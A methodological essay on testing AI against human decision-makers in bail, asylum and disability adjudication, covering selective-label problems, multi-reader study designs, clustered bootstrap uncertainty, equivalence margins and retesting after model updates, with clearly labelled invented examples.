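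*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences between New York City judges to avoid part of the problem. Judges who work the same shifts in the same courtroom receive comparable defendants, but some judges release a larger share. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 125 miss court. The algorithm then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to detain, so that it also releases 800. Because the lenient judge released all 900, researchers know which of them missed court. If 45 of the 100 people the algorithm detains had missed court, 105 of its remaining 800 did. The algorithm would then detain as many people as the strict judge, with 20 fewer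 missed appearances.

The comparison can test the algorithm's choice of which of the lenient judge's released defendants to detain, but not a decision to release any of the 100 people whom even that judge kept in jail. It also depends on judges being inconsistent. If they all detained the same people, one judge's releases could not show how another judge's detainees would have behaved if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) identifies this limitation and examines the risks and opportunities of training algorithms on the cases where experts agree.

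The study's best-known estimates, up to 24.7% less crime or up to 41.9% less jailing, come from a policy simulation. Evaluating any plan that releases people whom judges detained requires estimating how those people would have behaved, so these figures depend on more assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does. They are still strong evidence that judges' predictions could be improved.

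But prediction is only part of a bail judge's task. A judge may care more about preventing violence than about a missed hearing, or may consider what detention would do to a defendant's children. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities, but those results don't cover everything a judge might legitimately consider. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes predicting a fact, such as whether someone will reoffend, from judging what should follow from it. Two judges could agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court but disagree about whether that justifies jail.

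### Separating mistakes from different priorities

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) tries to establish when a judge has mispredicted by testing each judge separately. Rambachan points out that the earlier study pooled all the judges' decisions, so interpreting its result as evidence of mistakes requires assuming that judges have the same priorities and the same kinds of unrecorded information.

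The test first sets bounds on the missing outcomes. In the invented example, 150 of the defendants the lenient judge released missed court, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 that judge jailed would have done so if released. Between 150 and 250 of every 1,000 defendants would therefore miss court if all were released. Subtracting the 125 who missed court after the strict judge released them leaves between 25 and 125 among the 200 people the strict judge detained. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, calculate such bounds for groups with different levels of predicted risk.

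A judge has made a prediction mistake if they release people who are clearly more likely to miss court than others they detain. Suppose half of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, while at most 40% of those the judge detains from another group would have missed court if released. If the two groups differ only in facts that should matter for predicting risk, such as past missed hearings, the judge could have done better by detaining more people from the first group and fewer from the second. No unrecorded information could justify the pattern. But researchers have to decide which facts may affect a judge's priorities, and a wrong choice could make a difference in values look like a mistake.

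At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges failed this test because they did not distinguish enough between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. Rambachan estimates that automating only the decisions about these defendants would do at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. Replacing the judges entirely could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight detention receives. The data end in 2013, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

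*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the same differences between judges to improve the algorithm itself. If a "supremely lenient" judge released nearly everyone, those defendants would reveal the true average rate of misconduct. No such judge exists, so the paper extends the trend among lenient judges. If misconduct among released defendants is 14% for judges who release 70%, 16% for those who release 80% and 18% for those who release 90%, the estimate for releasing everybody is 20%. This works only if the trend continues beyond the most lenient real judge.

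Arnold and colleagues found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Their corrected algorithm removed the gap. It also corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, which lowered its mean squared error by 12.1%.

### Why asylum has no equivalent test

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) points out that a true answer may be observable, may exist without being available, or may not exist at all. Even reoffending is an imperfect standard, because the police do not catch everyone who reoffends. Asylum decisions are much harder to check. Nobody finds out what would have happened to people granted asylum if they had been sent back. Those who lose may be deported, but the court's record ends with the case, and persecutors seldom document what they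 do.

Better tracking would solve only part of the problem, because asylum decisions are about risk. Suppose 100 people each face a 20% chance of persecution, and the law regards that as enough for protection. If they all returned home, about 80 would be unharmed, even though all 100 were entitled to asylum. Later events also can't settle whether the harm they fear is serious enough to count as persecution, because that is partly a legal judgment.

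In 2003, New York's strictest immigration judge refused many people whom the most generous judge would have accepted, a difference large enough to compare lenient and strict decisions. Following those people after deportation could have provided some evidence about the risks they faced. Without such evidence, researchers can use the indeterminacy-error curve to calculate the minimum number of errors a court must have made, but they cannot identify which decisions were wrong, so they cannot score an AI system against the right ones.

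## How should human, AI and hybrid processes be compared?

A fair comparison gives the same real files to working adjudicators, to an AI system and to adjudicators who see the system's advice. It then compares one person who decides twice with one model run twice, and two people with two models. Radiologists have long run similar studies to find out whether software helps them read scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks software makers for such evidence, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to collect it.

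The example in this section is an agency that decides disability claims from written files and wants to know whether AI should advise its adjudicators or replace them. All results in the example are invented.

### Setting up the test

The agency should first write down which decision it is testing and what it hopes to show. For example, it could test whether AI advice makes two adjudicators less likely to disagree about an initial decision, without increasing wrongful refusals. A claim like "AI is better than our staff" is too vague to test.

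To choose the test files, the agency could sort recent claims by a written definition of "hard", such as having both physical and mental impairments, and draw 80 ordinary files and 40 hard ones at random. Hard files reveal the most about where people and systems fail, but a simple random sample of 120 might contain only a dozen. The FDA calls a study with added difficult cases a stress test, and warns that the added cases can change how people perform. They also change the average rate of disagreement. If two adjudicators disagree on 20% of ordinary files and 50% of hard ones, they disagree on 30% of the test files. But if only a tenth of the agency's claims are hard, they would disagree on 23% of its caseload. The agency should report both figures.

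The definition of a hard file must not depend on how either side performed. Choosing files on which the AI made mistakes in a trial run would make the AI look worse than it is, and choosing files on which adjudicators were overturned on appeal would do the same to the adjudicators. The files should also be unpublished, because a published case and its outcome may be in a model's training data. Posner and Saran preferred an experiment to published cases partly for this reason.

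Every group should work from the same material under the same instructions, because small changes in the task can affect the results. Katz and Zamir found that models applied legal rules somewhat less rigidly when asked to predict a judge's decision than when asked to make the decision themselves. However, Cowley, Natter and colleagues recommend allowing for differences between people and algorithms that have nothing to do with the ability under test (*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, 2022). People get tired, for example, so the agency should spread their files over several weeks and vary the order, even though a model could decide them all in one day.

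Whether a model outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and language models could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers were right about 69% of the time and local students 81%, so a model that scored 75% would do better than the online workers but worse than the students.

The agency should draw a random sample of its own adjudicators, because volunteers may differ from their colleagues, and give those sampled working time to take part. Wodziński and colleagues had to recruit through social media and their own contacts because no list of Polish disability assessors was available. Their participants had between zero and 24 years of experience on disability boards.

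Reports on AI often give few details about the people in the comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those gave the participants' time limit. An agency could adopt, unchanged, the list of details about human baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The list covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's.

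The last step is to specify the analysis before anyone decides a case. Both the FDA and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, recommend this. Without this step, an analyst who tested three models with five prompts each could publish whichever of the 15 combinations looked best.

The plan also has to cover unusable answers. In one test of models that grade other models' answers, 82% of Claude Haiku's outputs were invalid (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*). Dropping such outputs could make a system look consistent when it usually fails to decide.

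### Many readers and many cases

Radiologists use a study design called "multiple reader, multiple case". It treats both the readers and the cases as samples, because a hospital wants to know how the software will work with other doctors and patients.

In a fully crossed study, every adjudicator decides every file. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of files, but if each file took two hours, 120 files would take each adjudicator six weeks. In the example, each of 24 adjudicators decides 20 files, about a week's work. That makes 480 decisions, or four per file. The four decisions on each file form six pairs, so the 120 files yield 720 pairs.

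The agency should vary which adjudicators share files. If the same four people always shared the same 20 files, the study would compare only 36 of the 276 possible pairs of adjudicators. With varied assignments, it could compare nearly all of the pairs, on two or three files each.

Each adjudicator also decides five of their files a second time, which gives one repeated decision per file. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between readings of the same case. A claimant's history is probably easier to remember than a scan, so a gap of several months would be safer.

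Adding cases to a study cannot make up for having too few people judging them. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many patients a study would need to detect a given difference in accuracy between two ways of scanning for a tear in the aorta. It would need 170 patients with six people reading the scans and 213 with five. With three, even 2,000 patients would be too few.

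They recommend at least four readers if the results are to apply to readers in general. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, reviewed 34 studies of radiologists working with and without AI. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and a maximum of 18, so 24 adjudicators would be a large group by radiology's standards.

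### Matching AI runs with people

The agency runs each of three models with five wordings of the instructions and repeats every combination four times, which gives 60 runs per file and 7,200 in all. Any two runs on the same file make a pair, and there are four kinds of pair.

| What differs between the two runs | Pairs per file | Disagreement | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 4% | One adjudicator deciding twice: 12% |
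| Prompt | 480 | 9% | None, if all adjudicators have the same instructions |
| Model | 240 | 22% | Two adjudicators: 30% |
| Model and prompt | 960 | 25% | Two adjudicators with different instructions: not tested |

Adjudicators disagree in 216 of their 720 pairs, or 30%. The comparable rate for different models with the same prompt is 22%. Subtracting the repeat rates, as in a noise audit, leaves stable differences of 18 points for people (30 − 12) and 18 points for models (22 − 4). In this example, the models are more consistent than the adjudicators only because each model's answers change less often when a case is repeated.

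If the agency used one model and one prompt for all claimants, disagreement would fall from the 30% between adjudicators to the 4% between runs. If each office instead picked one of the 15 combinations of model and prompt at random, two offices would disagree on about 19% of claims.

Real models also tend to agree with themselves more than with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), another test of models that grade answers, found that repeated runs of the same model agreed 86% of the time, while different models agreed 76% of the time.

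Measuring the effect of the prompt requires the four repetitions. Suppose a model is equally likely to grant or refuse a claim under either of two prompts. In four runs each, it might grant three times under one prompt and once under the other, which looks like an effect of the wording. Comparing individual runs avoids this mistake, because over many files, runs with the same prompt would disagree as often as runs with different prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) therefore reports only the disagreement beyond what repeated runs produce. Feng and colleagues tested a similar correction on identical prompts. With two runs per prompt, the uncorrected method found a difference between them, and the corrected one found almost none.

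In the same study, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 made one model, Qwen, much more repeatable but increased the effect of rewording nearly fivefold. The agency should therefore test its prompts at the temperature it plans to use.

### How uncertain are the results?

The 720 pairs contain much less information than 720 independent comparisons would. They come from 480 decisions, and each adjudicator appears in 60 pairs. When one of the four adjudicators on a file dissents, that single decision produces three disagreeing pairs.

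Treating the pairs as independent would give the 30% a 95% interval of about 27% to 33%. Suppose the adjudicators were unanimous on 60 files, split three to one on 24 and split evenly on 36, which produces the 216 disagreements. Allowing for chance in which files were selected then widens the interval to roughly 25% to 35%, and allowing for chance in which adjudicators were selected widens it further.

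*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) describes a version of the bootstrap that allows for both. Each redraw takes 24 adjudicators and 120 files at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and keeps the decisions those adjudicators made on those files. The middle 95% of the results recalculated from the redraws form the interval. When the method is applied to disagreement, two copies of the same adjudicator must not be compared, because they would always agree.

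The mathematics is simplest for an average, such as the share of claims granted. Each adjudicator contributes 20 decisions and each file four, so

variance of the grant rate = (20 × adjudicator variance + 4 × file variance + remaining variance) / 480

An ordinary bootstrap resamples single decisions, which in effect replaces the 20 and the 4 with 1. Suppose the three variances are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.13, which fit a grant rate of 50% and a disagreement rate of 30%. The true standard error is then 4.4 percentage points, but the ordinary bootstrap gives only 2.3. Owen's method is cautious and gives about 5.5. No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, but Owen suggests subtracting twice the ordinary bootstrap's variance from the variance his method gives, which yields a standard error of about 4.4 here.

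When resampling files to compare groups, the agency should use the same drawn files for every group, because every group decided the same files. Three models are too few to resample. Hillis and Schartz advise researchers with fewer than four readers to limit their conclusions to those readers. By the same reasoning, the results would apply only to these three models, not to AI in general.

### Adding AI advice

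A separate group of 24 adjudicators decides the same 120 files with advice from one of the AI systems. The agency assigns adjudicators to the two groups at random. Both groups need the same general training, or the agency might mistake the effect of a refresher course for an effect of the AI.

Each adjudicator who gets AI advice should see output from a separate run of the system. If all four people on a file saw the same output, the test would not measure any disagreement caused by differences in the AI's advice on the same claim.

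Studies should also show people the AI's advice at the point when they would see it in practice. The FDA distinguishes software that readers see only after making their own assessment from software they can consult throughout. Showing the advice afterwards makes it possible to identify which decisions it changed, but people who have already reached a view may respond differently than if they had seen the advice from the start.

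Suppose 144 of this group's 720 pairs disagree, or 20% instead of 30%. The agency assigned people to the groups at random, so it can attribute the fall to the advice if the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The same people can also decide files both with and without AI. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* did this with prostate scans. Each of 16 readers assessed half of their 30 cases with AI and half without, and swapped the halves four weeks later. This prevents differences between groups of people from distorting the result, but readers may remember their earlier answers. The study divided 480 cases among the readers, which works out to one reader per case, so it could not show how often two readers disagreed.

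A change between someone's unaided and aided answers may not be due to the AI. *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* measured how well each reader's ordinary and AI-assisted scores agreed. In the disability example, adjudicators change their own decision on 12% of files without any advice, so only changes beyond that rate could be an effect of the AI.

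### What to report

The agency should publish decision rates, errors and shared errors alongside disagreement, because a more consistent process can still be worse. In the table, two panels have separately judged which decisions were wrong.

| | Adjudicators alone | One fixed AI system | Adjudicators with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions on a file disagree | 30% | 4% | 20% |
| Claims granted | 50% | 43% | 46% |
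| Wrong, according to a medical panel | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Wrong, according to a panel of appeal judges | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| Both of two decisions wrong, according to the medical panel | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The AI system makes fewer errors than the adjudicators by the medical panel's standard, but more by the appeal judges' standard. An agency that used only one panel would not know that the result depended on the choice of panel. Real results can be just as sensitive to who sets the standard. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared an AI system with the majority view of experts who looked for prolonged seizures in brain recordings. Leaving out one expert reduced the number of seizure cases from eight to three. The AI detected 87.5% of cases when all the experts were included, and between 75% and 100% when different experts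 were left out.

The last row of the table follows from two others. When two decisions disagree, exactly one is wrong, so

both wrong = error rate − disagreement / 2

A second run of the fixed AI system would repeat 18 of its 20 errors (90%), whereas a second adjudicator would repeat 9 of a colleague's 24 (38%). Adjudicators who receive advice make fewer errors, and two of them are no more likely to be wrong together than two without it.

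The agency should also report grant rates and errors for different groups of claimants. A study of 120 files can detect only large differences between groups. For an AI system, the agency can detect smaller differences by adding test files that differ in only one fact.

A test on paper cannot show how many people would appeal or how many would succeed. The agency needs a live trial to measure this, assigning claims to the processes at random. It should count successful appeals as a share of all refusals as well as of all appeals, since a process could have few reversals because people gave up.

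The amount of staff work depends on how the agency combines people and AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* counted staff work in eye screening when an AI system and a person each assess an image and another person settles any disagreement. If the first two assessments disagree on a share d of cases, each case needs an average of 1 + d human assessments when one of the two is made by AI, and 2 + d when both are made by people. If the disability agency's AI disagreed with adjudicators on 26% of files, each claim would need an average of 1.26 human decisions, compared with 2.3 for a process that starts with two people. But if the agency now uses one adjudicator per claim, adding the AI in this way would increase the number of human decisions by 26%.

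### How close is close enough?

An agency that only wants to show that a faster process is about as good as the present one has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Statisticians call this limit an equivalence margin. For an agency with 10,000 claims a year, a margin of 3 percentage points in the grant rate means accepting that up to 300 fewer people a year might receive benefits. The agency can call the processes equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

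Failing to find a significant difference does not show that advice leaves the grant rate unchanged. With the variances used above, comparing two separate groups of 24 adjudicators would measure the effect of advice on the grant rate to within about 9 points at best. The agency could therefore find no significant difference even if hundreds of people lost their benefits because of the advice. Meeting a 3-point margin would take more than 200 adjudicators in each group.

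A different design would reduce the uncertainty to about 5 points for the same amount of work. All 48 adjudicators would decide ten files with advice and ten different files without it, so their differences in severity would cancel out. But seeing advice on some files might change how they decide the others.

Radiologists also test whether two methods are interchangeable, which does not require knowing the correct answer. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* tested whether a simplified set of spine scans could replace the standard set. It compared how often two readers agreed when both used the standard scans with how often they agreed when one used the simplified set. For the disability agency, the equivalent test would compare the 30% disagreement between two adjudicators with the 26% between an adjudicator and the AI. The AI would appear to pass because 26% is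 lower, though both figures are uncertain. But a system can pass by giving the most popular answer, even when that answer is wrong.

When the judgment is a number, an AI system can pass a test of interchangeability with humans despite a large bias. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow* counted AI and human measurements of the heart as fully interchangeable if the average squared difference between the AI and experts was no larger than that between the experts themselves. Suppose judges' sentences for the same offender have a noise of 12 months. The average squared difference between two judges is then 12² + 12² = 288. An AI system that always gives 12 months more than the average judge would pass, because its average squared difference from a judge is also 288 (12² from its bias and 12² from the judge's noise). An agency that uses this test should set a separate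 margin for the average difference between the AI and the judges.

Some margins are easier to justify than others. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of children's hip X-rays, used a 3-degree margin that the researchers had agreed on beforehand. Doctors can say how a 3-degree error would affect a treatment decision. A margin for wrongful refusals is harder to justify, because deciding how many to accept in return for faster decisions is partly a political choice. An agency should therefore consult claimants' representatives before setting the margin.

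### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version that the agency tested. After any change to the model, the prompt or the software that prepares the files, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same files. Suppose the two versions give different decisions on 12% of files, while repeated runs of each version differ on 4%. The update then accounts for the other 8 percentage points. The grant rate might not reveal this change.

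The agency needs to know how often the system gives the same answer when a case is repeated, even if it believes nothing has changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran one fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons between two models' answers. At a temperature of zero, two runs on the same comparison disagreed 6.4% of the time. The same model won overall in all ten rounds, so an agency that checked only the overall result would have missed these disagreements.

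Reusing the same 120 files after every update would gradually weaken the test, since developers may adjust the system until it does well on those files. The FDA recommends drawing test cases from a growing collection, limiting how often each case is used, and keeping the cases and detailed results away from developers. Even a test on new files can miss rare failures. If a system makes no serious errors on 120 randomly chosen files, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 2.5%, or 250 claims in 10,000.

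The agency can also set rules for updates in advance. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes the FDA's draft framework for "predetermined change control plans", which cover some future changes to medical software. A benefits agency could specify in its contract which changes require a new test and which results would require a return to the old version. It should also retest its staff periodically, because they may come to rely on the advice more or less than they did in the trial.

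### Unfair comparisons

Several common comparisons favour one side or answer a different question from the one the agency asked.

| Comparison | What it would wrongly suggest |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model with disagreement across a whole court | A model is far steadier than an individual judge |
| AI that reads summaries with judges who hold hearings | AI handles the whole case more consistently, including whom to believe |
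| AI that refuses nearly every claim with judges who grant half | AI applies the law more evenly |
| The majority of 25 runs with one adjudicator's decision | A single AI decision is more reliable than a person's |
| The best of 15 AI systems, chosen after the test, with typical adjudicators | The chosen system will do as well on new claims |
| A typical AI run with the best of several people | AI is worse than the staff who would normally decide |
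| AI alone with adjudicators alone, when staff will see its advice | The combined process will be as accurate as the AI |

An agency should compare AI with the typical adjudicator, because a claimant cannot choose the best of several. The best human performance is a reasonable baseline for other purposes. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as its baseline, which is a sensible way to find out whether AI can beat strong researchers.

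Differences in the material given to people and AI systems do not always explain differences in their decisions, so their effect should be checked. In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o received only summaries of the two court rulings, but it received the agreed facts and both sides' briefs in full. Those documents contained the details that made the defendant sympathetic or unsympathetic, so the use of summaries probably does not explain why GPT-4o ignored those details.

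An agency that holds hearings could ask one group of adjudicators to decide cases from transcripts and another to decide the same cases from video recordings of the hearings. Comparing the groups would show how much seeing and hearing the claimant changes decisions, and how much it increases or reduces disagreement among adjudicators. The transcript group is the fair comparison for an AI system that reads transcripts.
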